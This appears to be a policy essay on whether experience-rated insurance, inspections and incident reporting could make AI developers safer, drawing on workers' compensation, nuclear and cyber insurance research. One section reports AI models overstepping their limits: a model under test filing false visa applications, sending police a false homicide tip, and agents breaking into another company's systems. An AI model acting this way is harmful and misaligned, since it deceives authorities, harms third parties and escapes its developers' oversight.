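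Thomason and Pozzebon also found that high-wage firms put more emphasis on safety, while low-wage firms put more on managing claims. One possible reason is that skilled workers cost more to replace. If AI developers behave similarly, they might work hardest to prevent harm to their most valuable customers and mostly dispute everyone else's claims.

In case studies of Ontario's rebate program by the Institute for Work & Health (2005), nearly three-quarters of managers said the program was influencing them to make their workplaces safer. Managers at firms that paid surcharges were more likely to cite money as their motive, while those at firms that received rebates mostly cited concern for their employees. This suggests that some of the firms that received rebates would have been safe without them, though managers have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they care about safety.

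Working conditions are a more direct measure than claims or interviews. *Experience Rating and Work-Related Health and Safety* (Lengagne, 2016) compared changes in premiums with measures of poor working conditions across French industry and construction in 2005, allowing for firms to respond differently to increases and decreases. The results are consistent with experience rating improving working conditions. But they describe whole sectors in a single year, so they cannot show that a particular firm bought better equipment because its premium rose. Lengagne calls for more research on how firms respond.

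Roberts reviews evidence that many employers know too little about insurance pricing for the incentive to work, so some may not respond to it. This should be less of a problem for a large AI developer, which can afford actuaries, than for a small business that deploys an AI agent.

### Paying for the safeguard itself

An insurer that knows which precaution it wants can pay for it directly. Ohio's state workers' compensation fund, for example, gives employers grants that cover part of the cost of equipment that makes work safer. In a 2014 study of 468 employers, Steven Wurzelbacher and colleagues reported that claims fell by about two-thirds among workers whose jobs the equipment changed. That drop is larger than any the studies above found for experience rating, but it covers only the affected jobs. Employers also chose when to apply for a grant, so if many applied after a run of injuries,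 some of the drop would have happened anyway, as it did in California.

Finland offered farmers a discount on their premiums for avoiding claims, without telling them how. Risto Rautiainen and colleagues found in 2005 that claims fell by about 10 percent, mainly claims for less serious injuries. Farmers may have become more careful, or they may have stopped claiming for minor injuries to keep the discount.

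Grants suit hazards with a known remedy. An AI fund could help small developers pay for secure computers for testing their models, much as Ohio helps pay for equipment. For many other AI risks, nobody yet knows which safeguard works best. A premium has an advantage for these risks because it rewards a developer for finding a solution the fund's staff have not thought of, provided the harm results in claims.

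### Preventing injuries and getting people back to work

An employer can also lower its claims costs by helping injured workers return sooner, perhaps with lighter duties. This is often good for the worker, but it does not prevent the injury. Similarly, if an AI developer's agent deletes a customer's files, the developer could restore them from a backup within an hour. The claim would be much smaller, but the agent would be just as likely to delete files again.

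The best recent evidence on return to work comes from the Netherlands, where employers' premiums can depend on how many of their workers go on long-term sick leave or disability benefits, whether or not work caused the illness. In 2014 the Dutch government extended this experience rating to temporary and agency workers. Large firms now paid according to their own record, medium-sized firms paid a mix of their own rate and their sector's, and small firms paid only their sector's rate. Premiums could reach 9 percent of labor costs.

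Jansen, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick-Listed Workers?*, used surveys of people who had been on sick leave for nine months. They compared how often employers of different sizes had adapted work for sick employees before and after the reform. Experience rating made no significant difference, either for temporary workers, whose employers gained the incentive, or for permanent workers at smaller firms, whose employers lost it.

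Jansen and colleagues suggest that employers may have acted before the ninth month or been unaware of the new rules, or that the effect may have been too small for their survey to detect. Most earlier studies found that experience rating reduces the number of people who go on disability benefits. If employers did not achieve this by adapting the work, Jansen and colleagues add, they may have hired healthier people or discouraged sick workers from applying.

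Earlier Dutch research is also mixed. When the government stopped experience rating for small firms in 2003, more of their workers went on disability benefits, but the number did not measurably fall when the policy returned in 2008. By then employers had to cover two years of sick pay, which already gave them a strong reason to get people back to work. Another study of the 2014 reform found a large drop in disability claims among temporary workers and attributed almost none of it to experience rating. The reform had also introduced stricter health checks. An AI fund might likewise have little effect on developers already under strong pressure from regulators or customers.

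The reform's one clear effect was to make rated firms more likely to leave the public sick-leave scheme and either insure privately or manage the cost themselves. Earlier research on Dutch disability insurance found that firms with few claims were the most likely to leave. A public AI fund that let developers opt out could lose its safest members this way, and would then have to raise premiums for those who stayed.

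### When regulators hold premiums down

Everything above assumes that insurers can charge the premiums their formulas produce. In many American states they needed a regulator's permission to do so. During the 1980s the cost of workers' compensation claims rose quickly, and regulators often refused or reduced the increases that insurers requested. Lower premiums helped employers in the short run, but they also reduced what employers paid for accidents.

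A firm's premium is the class rate multiplied by a modifier based on its own record, so holding down the class rate also reduces what the firm saves by having a good record. If a firm would pay $80,000 a year with a modifier of 0.8 and $120,000 with a modifier of 1.2, the better record saves it $40,000 a year. If the regulator holds the class rate 30 percent below the level that would cover claims, the saving falls to $28,000, even though the experience-rating formula is unchanged.

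In *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Harrington and Danzon (2000) tested whether low premiums led to higher claims, using data from 23 states and the District of Columbia for 1984 to 1990. They measured price control by the gap between the premium increase insurers asked for and the increase they got, and by the share of premiums in the residual market, a pool for employers that no insurer would cover voluntarily at the permitted price. They compared each measure with the growth of claims costs in the following year, controlling for changes in benefits and lasting differences between states.

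Costs relative to payroll grew by an average of about 7 percent a year. Growth was about 1.8 percentage points faster the next year where the requested rate was 10 percent higher relative to the approved one. It was about 3.7 points faster where the residual market's share was 10 percentage points larger. These effects are substantial and suggest that regulators who tried to protect employers from rising costs made costs rise more.

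Harrington and Danzon could not show how much of the increase came from additional injuries. Workers may have reported more of their injuries or stayed off work longer. Insurers may have spent less on helping employers prevent accidents, since they could not recover the money. Safer employers also had a reason to insure themselves, because insurers had to cover the pool's losses and passed some of the cost on to their other customers. If safer employers left, the employers remaining in the insurance data would be more dangerous on average, even if no workplace had changed. The results held when Harrington and Danzon adjusted for the growth of self-insurance, which they could only estimate.

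The findings also depend heavily on two small states. Without Rhode Island, the relationship is still positive but no longer statistically significant. Without South Dakota, it is stronger, and without both, it is about the same as in the full sample.

Rhode Island was an extreme case. Insurers' losses exceeded their revenue by $56.2 million in 1988, and as they left the state, 90 percent of employers ended up in the pool, according to Thomason, Schmidle and Burton's *Workers' Compensation* (2001). By 1990 the industry's rating organization was asking for a 132 percent rate increase. The state responded by setting up its own insurer, settling disputes faster and bringing employers, unions and others together on an advisory council.

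A public AI fund would probably face the same pressure. Premiums would need to rise most after a surge in claims, when developers would complain loudest that they could not afford them. Politicians worried about foreign competition might well agree. If the fund held everyone's premium down, the most dangerous developers would benefit most, because they would have owed the largest increases.

A government that wanted to help developers could do less damage to their safety incentives by giving each one a fixed sum that did not depend on its claims. A developer that received $5 million a year and paid its full premium would still save as much by preventing an accident as it would without the payment.

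## How much of the fall in claims is harm that goes unreported?

Part of the fall in claims under experience rating comes from injuries that go unreported, but researchers have not been able to measure that part directly. The best test so far, on small firms in California, suggests that unreported injuries explain little of the fall there. Evidence from Ontario suggests that employers there were managing claims more than preventing injuries. Unreported harm would be harder to measure under a fund for AI harms than in either place, since many victims will not know that an AI system was involved and the developer holds most of the records.

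### Hiding an injury instead of preventing it

Neuhauser and colleagues calculated that a $3,700 claim can cost a small Californian employer $12,000 in extra premiums. The employer therefore saves $8,300 if the injured worker lets it pay the bill privately.

The option of paying privately also makes prevention less attractive. Suppose a machine guard costs $1,000 and removes a one-in-ten chance of that injury. An employer that reports every injury would buy the guard because it saves an average of $1,200 in premiums, but one that would pay privately saves only $370 and wouldn't buy it. The employer also has to pay for the guard in advance, while hiding an injury costs nothing until somebody gets hurt.

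Car insurers have the same difficulty. *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) separates two choices that Dutch drivers make: how much care to take and whether to claim after an accident. A premium tied to past claims affects both, so an insurer that sees only the number of claims cannot tell which changed.

California's workers' compensation premium formula gives employers a reason to hide small claims. Since 2017, it has counted the cost of each claim in full up to a threshold, which ranges from $4,500 to $75,000, and excluded any cost above it, according to the state's rating bureau, WCIRB. For a firm with a $10,000 threshold, a $10,000 injury counts as much against it as a $200,000 one, but the firm can far more easily pay for the smaller one itself.

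Injured Workers Online's *Claims suppression & other harms* lists ways that employers in Ontario suppress claims. Some ask a worker to take sick days instead of claiming, or offer the whole staff a bonus if no one reports an accident, which puts pressure on anyone who gets hurt. Others fight valid claims through appeals, or dismiss the worker for a supposedly unrelated reason. The group campaigns against experience rating, so its list is better evidence of what employers can do than of how often they do it. It cites a *Toronto Star* investigation that found employers reporting "no lost time" even when the worker had been in hospital.

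These methods affect the claims data differently:

| What the employer does | Effect on the number of claims | Effect on the average cost of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Discourages workers from reporting** | Falls, mainly for minor injuries | Rises |
| **Pays the worker or doctor privately** | Falls, mainly for minor injuries | Rises |
| **Reports a lost-time injury as needing medical care only** | Total unchanged, but fewer lost-time claims | Falls |
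| **Contests claims** | More denials | Falls if it contests mostly expensive claims |
| **Presses workers to return early** | Unchanged at first, though some claims may reopen | Falls at first |

Some of this behavior is hard to distinguish from good management. An employer that gives a worker with a sprained wrist a week of desk work may be helping the worker recover or keeping a lost-time injury off its record, and the claims data look the same in both cases.

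### Counting what is missing

*Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating* (Gong 2017) estimates that drivers in a Chinese car insurance market with experience rating did not report 24 percent of their accidents. Those accidents accounted for only about 5 percent of losses, so the average unreported accident cost about a sixth as much as the average reported one. Gong inferred the unreported accidents from a model of drivers' choices.

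The claims captured most of the losses by value but missed a quarter of the accidents. Those missing accidents matter to an insurer that wants to learn from small accidents before a large one happens. Drivers who don't report an accident mostly give up their own money, whereas an employer that hides an injury may leave the worker without benefits.

American researchers have compared the workplace injuries recorded in a federal survey of employers with those in workers' compensation claims. In a 2008 paper, Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff matched individual cases across the two sources in six states and concluded that both missed many injuries that had kept people off work. Later comparisons in single states, including Washington, also found missing cases.

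The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose the survey lists 600 injuries and the compensation records list 800, with 480 on both. The compensation records then include 80 percent of the injuries in the survey. If they include 80 percent of all injuries, the true total is 1,000, of which 80 are on neither list. This assumes that an injury missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. But the survey relies on employers' own injury logs, so an employer that hides an injury from its insurer may well leave it out of the survey too, which would make the true total higher than the estimate.

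British Columbia's provincial insurer paid the Institute for Work & Health and Prism Economics and Analysis to study claim suppression. Their 2020 study found that injured workers commonly fail to claim, according to the institute's *Experience rating*. Suppression is only one reason they don't claim. Workers may also not know that the insurer covers an injury, or may think a small claim is not worth the paperwork.

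None of these counts measures how much of the fall in claims under experience rating is concealment, because many injuries would go unreported under any premium. Concealment contributes to the fall only if the share of injuries reported drops. Suppose workers suffer 100 injuries a year and report 70, and experience rating then cuts claims to 64, a fall of about 9 percent. Injuries may have fallen to about 91, with workers reporting the same share as before. Or there may still have been 100, with the reported share down from 70 percent to 64. A fairly small change in reporting could therefore account for the entire effect that the better studies found.

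### Ontario's lost-time claims

Ontario's pattern of claims gives some reason to suspect that a fall in claims may overstate the fall in harm. The province assigned each firm a rating factor, which determined how much the firm gained or lost when its claims costs were below or above average. Emile Tompa's team found that firms with higher factors had fewer lost-time claims than similar firms with lower factors, but more claims without lost time, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012).

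If those firms had simply been safer, claims with and without lost time should both have been lower. Claims without lost time increased, which suggests that some injuries moved from the first category to the second. Firms with higher factors also had no fewer claims for permanent impairment, which is harder to hide or reclassify.

These firms also had more denied claims, more claims in which they obtained relief from some of the cost, and more claims that reopened after three years, when new costs no longer affected their bill. This fits the idea that they worked harder to reduce what they paid. A claim could reopen that late if a worker returned to work too early and later got worse.

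But the study could not establish whether firms had found suitable work for injured employees or had just kept lost time off the books. Claims can also be denied for reasons other than an employer's appeal, and better prevention of minor injuries may have contributed to the fall in lost-time claims.

In British Columbia, by contrast, Campolieti and colleagues found that claims for medical care alone and claims for short-term disability both fell after experience rating began. Reclassifying disability claims as medical-only would have increased the number of medical-only claims, so it cannot be the main explanation. More unreported injuries or safer workplaces could have reduced both types of claim.

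### The average-cost test

Neuhauser and colleagues looked for signs that employers were hiding claims by examining the cost of reported claims. Small employers usually cannot afford to pay for a serious injury themselves, so they will hide mainly cheap claims. This should raise the average cost of the claims they report.

Suppose a group of firms has 80 claims of $1,000 and 20 claims of $30,000, an average of $6,800. If the firms hide ten of the $1,000 claims, the average rises to about $7,440. If they prevent a tenth of each kind, it stays at $6,800.

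In the team's preliminary results, small Californian firms newly subject to experience rating had roughly 8 to 11 percent fewer claims by the third year than similar unrated firms. The average cost of a claim did not change. The team concluded that the firms had become safer.

RAND later found that total losses fell by 6 to 9 percent, according to WorkCompCentral. This supports the same conclusion, because hiding cheap claims would hardly reduce losses. In the example above, hiding ten cheap claims cuts the total cost by only 1.5 percent, and the firms would have to hide about half of their cheap claims to cut it by 6 percent.

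The test is much weaker against the other methods in the table, because they lower the average cost. If the firms in the example hid ten cheap claims and also cut the cost of the expensive ones by about 10 percent, by contesting them or hurrying people back to work, the average would barely change. The team's own version of the test used logarithms, which gave expensive claims less weight, so the cut would have to be closer to 30 percent. Those efforts would also reduce total losses, as RAND found.

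A rise in the average cost per claim would not have proved that firms were hiding claims, either. Better housekeeping and non-slip floors might prevent many bruises but few amputations, which would raise the average even if workers reported every injury.

The test also covers only small firms near the threshold for experience rating. A large firm can afford to pay for more serious injuries privately and may have staff to manage claims. The later study by Zhang and colleagues covers larger Californian employers too, but it measures safety by how often claims are filed, so its results don't show whether injuries were prevented or hidden.

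Given the Californian evidence, small firms are unlikely to have achieved most of their reduction in claims by hiding minor injuries. That evidence doesn't show how much of the reduction came from fighting claims or shortening absences, the two practices on which the Ontario evidence is most worrying.

### Paying employers to report

One remedy is to give small claims less weight, as NCCI does by discounting medical-only claims, but employers then gain by keeping claims medical-only. A $5,000 claim counts as $1,500 if it covers only medical care and as $5,000 if it also covers lost wages.

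Two Australian states gave employers a financial incentive to report quickly. From January 2009, a South Australian employer that lodged a claim within two working days of learning about an injury got a rebate on its excess, the part of each claim that it normally paid itself. The rebate could equal the worker's benefits for the first two weeks. From July 2010, a Tasmanian employer that took more than three working days to report had to pay the worker's benefits itself for each day it was late.

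*Effectiveness of employer financial incentives in reducing time to report worker injury* (Lane, Gray and colleagues, 2018) examined 1.47 million claims from these two states and four other Australian jurisdictions between 2006 and 2012. After the changes, the median time between an injury and the employer's report fell by 1.6 days in South Australia and 5.4 days in Tasmania, allowing for trends elsewhere.

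Employers may not be the reason injuries were reported faster in South Australia. Workers there began telling their employers about injuries 4.7 days sooner, while the time employers took to pass the report on did not change significantly. The typical employer had already been reporting within two days. Workers may have come forward faster because the same package of laws let them receive up to 13 weeks of benefits while the insurer was still deciding. Among slower employers, reporting times got longer. Lane and colleagues suggest that employers who had missed the two-day deadline had less reason to hurry because they could no longer earn the rebate. Tasmania's charge did not have this flaw because it accrued daily.

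The Tasmanian data could not show whether workers or employers had sped up. Insurers there also took 4.6 days longer to decide on claims, perhaps because the new rules gave them more paperwork, and this delay offset most of the initial time savings.

The study measured delay among claims that insurers accepted, so it provides little evidence about injuries that nobody reported. If the incentives had led people to report many injuries that would otherwise have gone unreported, claims should have risen. Claims did not jump significantly in either state relative to the others, though South Australia's grew slightly faster afterward. This is only weak evidence, because the global financial crisis was affecting claims at the same time.

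A bonus for quick reporting is unlikely to sway an employer that means to conceal an injury. A penalty might work better, but it has to be large if the employer will probably escape it. If hiding an injury saves $8,300 and the insurer discovers one hidden injury in ten, the penalty has to exceed $83,000 to make hiding injuries unprofitable on average. South Australia's maximum fine for late lodgement was A$1,000. Manitoba took measures against claim suppression in 2014 and reviewed how it set premiums, but the Institute for Work & Health reports no results.

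### When the victim doesn't know

In May 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing filled in a visa application on the State Department's public website. It submitted 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the activity in late September and contacted the department on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had not processed any of the applications. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

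A worker with a broken arm knows about the injury and usually knows who the employer is. Someone who receives a false visa application or a false tip, by contrast, sees only a form or message that a person could have written. Sometimes the victim finds out first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But when there is no visible damage, the developer's logs may be the only evidence that a model was responsible.

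A developer can therefore keep its record clean by not looking for incidents, an option an employer hardly has. Anthropic found these incidents itself. If a competitor's models had done the same things but it had never searched its logs, it would have had nothing to report. A fund that raised premiums for each incident a developer discovered would charge the most to the developer that searched hardest. Developers might also keep fewer logs or limit what their investigators write down, as companies' lawyers already do after some cyber breaches.

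Poor records would also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. In the earlier invented example, with a credibility of 0.9 and victims claiming for 60 percent of the harm, the developer saved $3.09 million in premiums by buying a $3 million precaution. If missing records cut the share claimed to 30 percent, the precaution would save only $1.55 million, and the developer would no longer buy it. Its premium would be half as high even though its models had become no safer.

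Claims also leave out misconduct that causes little or no loss, such as the visa applications. Nobody would have made a claim over them, so a premium based on claims would not have reflected them. But an insurer would want to know that a model under test had been submitting false forms to a government for months.

### The October statement and existing duties

On October 9 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by telling all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They said this was "not optional". They also expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement and adopt safeguards against similar incidents. Until then the administration had described its approach to AI regulation as voluntary.

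The statement named no penalty for a company that stays silent. Eastland describes the threatened consequences as unspecified, though President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so more detailed rules could follow in early 2027.

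"Immediately" could also be measured from two different points. If it means soon after a company learns of an incident, Anthropic reported the May application within a few weeks at most. If it means soon after the incident happens, the report was more than four months late. The Australian deadlines ran from the day the employer became aware of the injury, which works because employers usually find out quickly. For AI developers, the same rule would reward slow detection. A fund could instead measure the delay from the incident itself and charge less when the developer's own monitoring found it.

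Some statutes already require developers to report incidents, but mainly grave ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, a term that mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, without undue delay. Twenty unprocessed visa applications would probably not qualify under either law. An insurer that relied on reports of such serious incidents would receive very few and would learn almost nothing about how developers' everyday records compare.

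### Shared databases

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to collect more information. Companies would have to disclose severe incidents publicly, much as American securities rules require for cyberattacks. For other incidents, the federal standards agency NIST would run a voluntary, anonymized database like the one NASA runs for pilots and others to report aviation safety problems. Insurers would also pool what they learn from their customers. Many of the report's contributors work for insurance companies, which would benefit from such data, and a few work for OpenAI or Anthropic.

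They cite as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims. They say doctors used the data to develop better practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply. But the project studied claims that patients had already brought, so it did not depend on doctors reporting their own mistakes.

Companies have much less reason to withhold reports from an anonymized database, because a report cannot raise the premium of the company that filed it. A fund could use these reports to find common failures and set average premiums for the industry, but it would need named incidents for experience rating, which means charging some developers more than others based on their records.

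A fund could accept anonymous reports of near misses and require named reports of harm to others. It would then have to make hiding harm unprofitable. If disclosing an incident adds $1 million to a developer's premiums and the fund discovers one in five hidden incidents, it has to charge more than $5 million for each one it discovers. If it discovers only one in fifty, the charge has to exceed $50 million, which a small developer may not be able to pay.

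Better detection therefore helps a fund more than harsher penalties do. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A fund could go further by requiring developers to keep logs for a fixed period, and by presuming that a developer's model caused the harm if the relevant logs were missing. This presumption would only help victims who suspected that a model was involved, so the fund would also need to search some logs without waiting for a claim.

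## Can insurers inspect firms and make them safer?

An insurer that pays for a firm's accidents has a reason to look for dangers before anyone gets hurt. There is good evidence that government inspectors reduce workplace injuries, but much less evidence about inspectors who work for insurers. The strongest case for insurers comes from nuclear power, where one pool provides liability insurance for every American reactor and the technology changes slowly. An AI fund would have to inspect systems that change every few months and that their own developers struggle to assess.

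### What an inspector can demand

Suppose an insurer sends an engineer to a furniture factory. The engineer reads past claims, walks around the workshop and notices that workers have taken the guard off a saw because it slows them down. The engineer reports this to the factory and to the insurer's underwriter, who decides which clients to cover and at what price. The underwriter can raise the premium, make the factory bear more of each loss, or refuse to renew the policy unless the guard is back within 30 days. But an insurer can't fine the factory or shut it down, and its threat not to renew is weak if another insurer will cover the factory without the guard.

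Many insurers can also refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the terms of its policy. In a no-fault system this would punish the victim, so workers' compensation insurers must generally pay an injured worker even if the employer ignored all of the insurer's recommendations. An AI fund could pay the victim and then recover part of the money from a developer that had broken the fund's safety conditions.

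Monitoring can change behavior. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer. Drivers who don't volunteer might respond less.

### Why an insurer may do too little

An insurer often can't keep the benefit of making a client safer. Suppose it spends $100,000 on engineering help that cuts a client's expected claims by $60,000 a year. If the client stays for three years at the same premium, the insurer gains $80,000. If a rival notices the improvement and wins the client after one year by offering a lower premium, the insurer loses $40,000. Experience rating has a similar effect, because the client's premium falls as its record improves. The client then gains from the help and should be willing to pay for it, but a small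 firm may not know that it needs any.

This problem is smaller for an insurer without competitors. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance that found monopoly insurers invested more in prevention than competing ones. A compulsory fund with a single insurer would have the same advantage, and its clients could not drop their cover after becoming safer.

Insurers may also withhold safety advice because they can be sued if it is bad. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer whose engineers had inspected a building site before a hoist fell and killed several workers. Many states have since protected workers' compensation insurers from such suits. A law creating an AI fund could give it the same protection, and the fund would still have a reason to inspect carefully because it would pay for harm caused by problems its inspectors missed.

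Inspections cost money too, so insurers give most of their attention to their largest clients. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million receive far more scrutiny than the rest. A leading AI developer would easily qualify for that scrutiny, while a dental practice that uses an AI agent to book appointments would probably just get a questionnaire.

### What government inspections achieved

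The best test of safety inspections comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent more. The cost figure is less dependable because a few expensive claims can dominate it. The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival.

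Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened. Accidents tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison would include that fall in the estimated effect of inspections.

Levine and colleagues, who measured injuries through compensation claims, found that the decline at inspected employers was not concentrated in small claims, which are the easiest to hide. This makes it less likely that employers had begun to hide more injuries, and it makes the result stronger evidence of prevention than most of the research on premiums. The effect is about as large as the better estimates for experience rating.

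Studies without random selection mostly agree. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, reviewed research on the federal workplace safety agency and found that accidents usually fell for two to five years after an inspection. The effect was largest when inspectors found violations and on their first visit to a workplace. Leeth concluded that the agency should spread its visits over many firms instead of returning to a few. But Leeth found no evidence that more inspections or larger fines would make American workplaces much safer overall, and thought that wages, workers' compensation and the courts gave employers far stronger incentives.

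Inspections seem to work partly because of penalties. A 2016 review led by Emile Tompa found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An insurer would have to use premiums or the threat of refusing cover in place of fines.

### The thinner evidence on insurers' visits

No comparable randomized study of insurers' inspections seems to exist. Libby Moore, Steven Wurzelbacher and Taylor Shockey interviewed staff at nine private and state-fund workers' compensation insurers for a 2018 paper. The insurers collected a great deal of information about hazards and safety programs at their clients' workplaces, but the researchers noted that few studies of this work had been published. Insurers may well know whether their visits prevent injuries, but they have little reason to publish findings their competitors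 could use.

Washington State is an intermediate case, because one department both inspects workplaces and runs the state's workers' compensation fund. Research by the department's own staff, published in 2003 and 2012, found that among factories and other fixed workplaces, claims fell more at those that had an enforcement inspection than at those that had no visit. The evidence was less clear for consultation visits, in which the department gives advice and does not issue fines. Employers request these visits, and those that do may differ from other employers in ways the studies could not measure.

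A private insurer's visit is usually more like a consultation than an enforcement inspection, so it may not achieve the 9.4 percent reduction found in California, though a client may fear losing its cover more than paying a small fine. In the old coal-mining data, deaths rose less in states without a public insurance fund, but the data can't separate the effect of private insurers' inspectors from the effect of their prices.

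An insurer could find out fairly cheaply whether its inspections make firms safer. If it had only enough engineers to visit half of its clients each year, it could choose that half at random and compare their claims with those of the clients it didn't visit. An AI compensation fund could do this with the thousands of businesses that deploy agents, but not with the leading developers, because there are too few of them to compare.

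### Nuclear power

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Its members are ordinary insurance companies. Reactor owners must carry this insurance, so ANI can spend money on making a plant safer without worrying that a rival will take the client.

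American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs engineers, radiation protection specialists and people who have worked in reactor operations. They inspect plants, review incidents and planned modifications, and assess new kinds of reactor, according to ANI's *Engineering*. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says that site visits are meant to reduce the insured risk and collect information for setting premiums. The inspectors' findings feed into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. ANI can therefore charge a badly run plant more before anything goes wrong, and a fund for rare AI harms would need to be able to do the same with developers.

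There is some evidence that the factor measures real differences in safety. Trout reports that it correlates with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's inspector, and with a usually private safety index from the industry's own inspection body. But ANI stays in touch with both organizations to avoid duplicating their work, so all three may rely partly on the same information.

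Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government's experts did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer. Some of the difference may have been caution, since insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand, which makes accidents look more likely than the insurers think they are.

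Insurers look hardest for the harms they expect to pay for. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) describes how engineers at ANI, an insurance pool, began inspecting plants with attention to workers' routine radiation exposure. ANI had originally prepared for major accidents, but claims over routine exposure were becoming a more realistic source of losses. An AI insurer would likewise have little reason to inspect for a harm that its policy excluded or that victims could never trace to the developer.

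The other main insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the power companies. It mainly covers damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* describes a loss-prevention department with its own nuclear engineers. It also reports that NEIL can charge members ten times their annual premium after large losses, but has never done so. One company's bad accident could therefore be very expensive for the rest.

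NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The industry set up INPO after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, inspect each plant and give their criticisms privately to its managers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this frank but private review and to the involvement of chief executives. In one case, a power company did not act on INPO's warnings, and INPO took the exceptional step of sending them to the company's board and the federal regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

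American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time by the late 2000s. This measures reliability, which is related to safety but isn't the same thing, and INPO was only one of several influences on it. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies. The government had its own inspectors at the plants throughout, and nobody can say how safe the reactors would have been without the insurers. The nuclear case therefore shows that insurers can run a serious inspection program alongside a strong regulator, but not that they could replace one.

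### The argument over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers already do much of what regulators and courts do. Insurers decide which precautions are worthwhile, check whether clients take them, and investigate what went wrong after an accident. They see claims from many firms, so they can notice patterns that no single firm would. Unlike government inspectors, they also lose money if they misjudge a risk.

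Some insurers have gone well beyond inspecting their own clients. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Property insurers graded local building codes and pressed towns to tighten them. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such successes are less common than enthusiasts suggest. Insurers can't easily stop rivals from benefiting from their research, and they may underprice a risk to win business or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety. Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible, the first part of each loss that the client pays, as an absence of insurance, because it gives the client a reason to be careful only about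 the uninsured part.

A deeper objection is that insurers would have nothing to sell without risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue answer that once an insurer has set a premium, it profits if claims fall, and that lower risk lets it offer cheaper cover to more customers. Some scholars suspect insurers of deliberately keeping long-run risk high, but Abraham and Schwarcz dispute this, even though they are skeptical that insurers make firms safer.

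The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses quite effectively, and most of the successes involve mutuals. An early example began in 1835, when the Rhode Island mill owner Zachariah Allen asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer from fire. His insurer refused, so he and other mill owners formed a mutual that insured well-protected mills and inspected them.

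A compulsory no-fault fund with one insurer would avoid several of the problems Abraham and Schwarcz describe, because no rival could undercut its prices or copy its research. But if its inspectors were lax or mistaken, no competitor could expose their failures by doing better. A public fund that could cover a deficit by raising everyone's levy would also have much less money at stake than a private insurer.

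### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar attacks, is probably a closer guide to AI than nuclear power is, because software changes quickly and attackers adapt to their targets' defenses. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff examined the record of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) and concluded that insurers would find it very hard to judge how safe a particular AI developer is.

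Trout reports research finding that cyber premiums depend heavily on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. A hospital with careful security may therefore pay about as much as a careless one of the same size. In another study of the industry, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded that better data and technology had changed insurers' behavior very little and had a "largely symbolic" effect.

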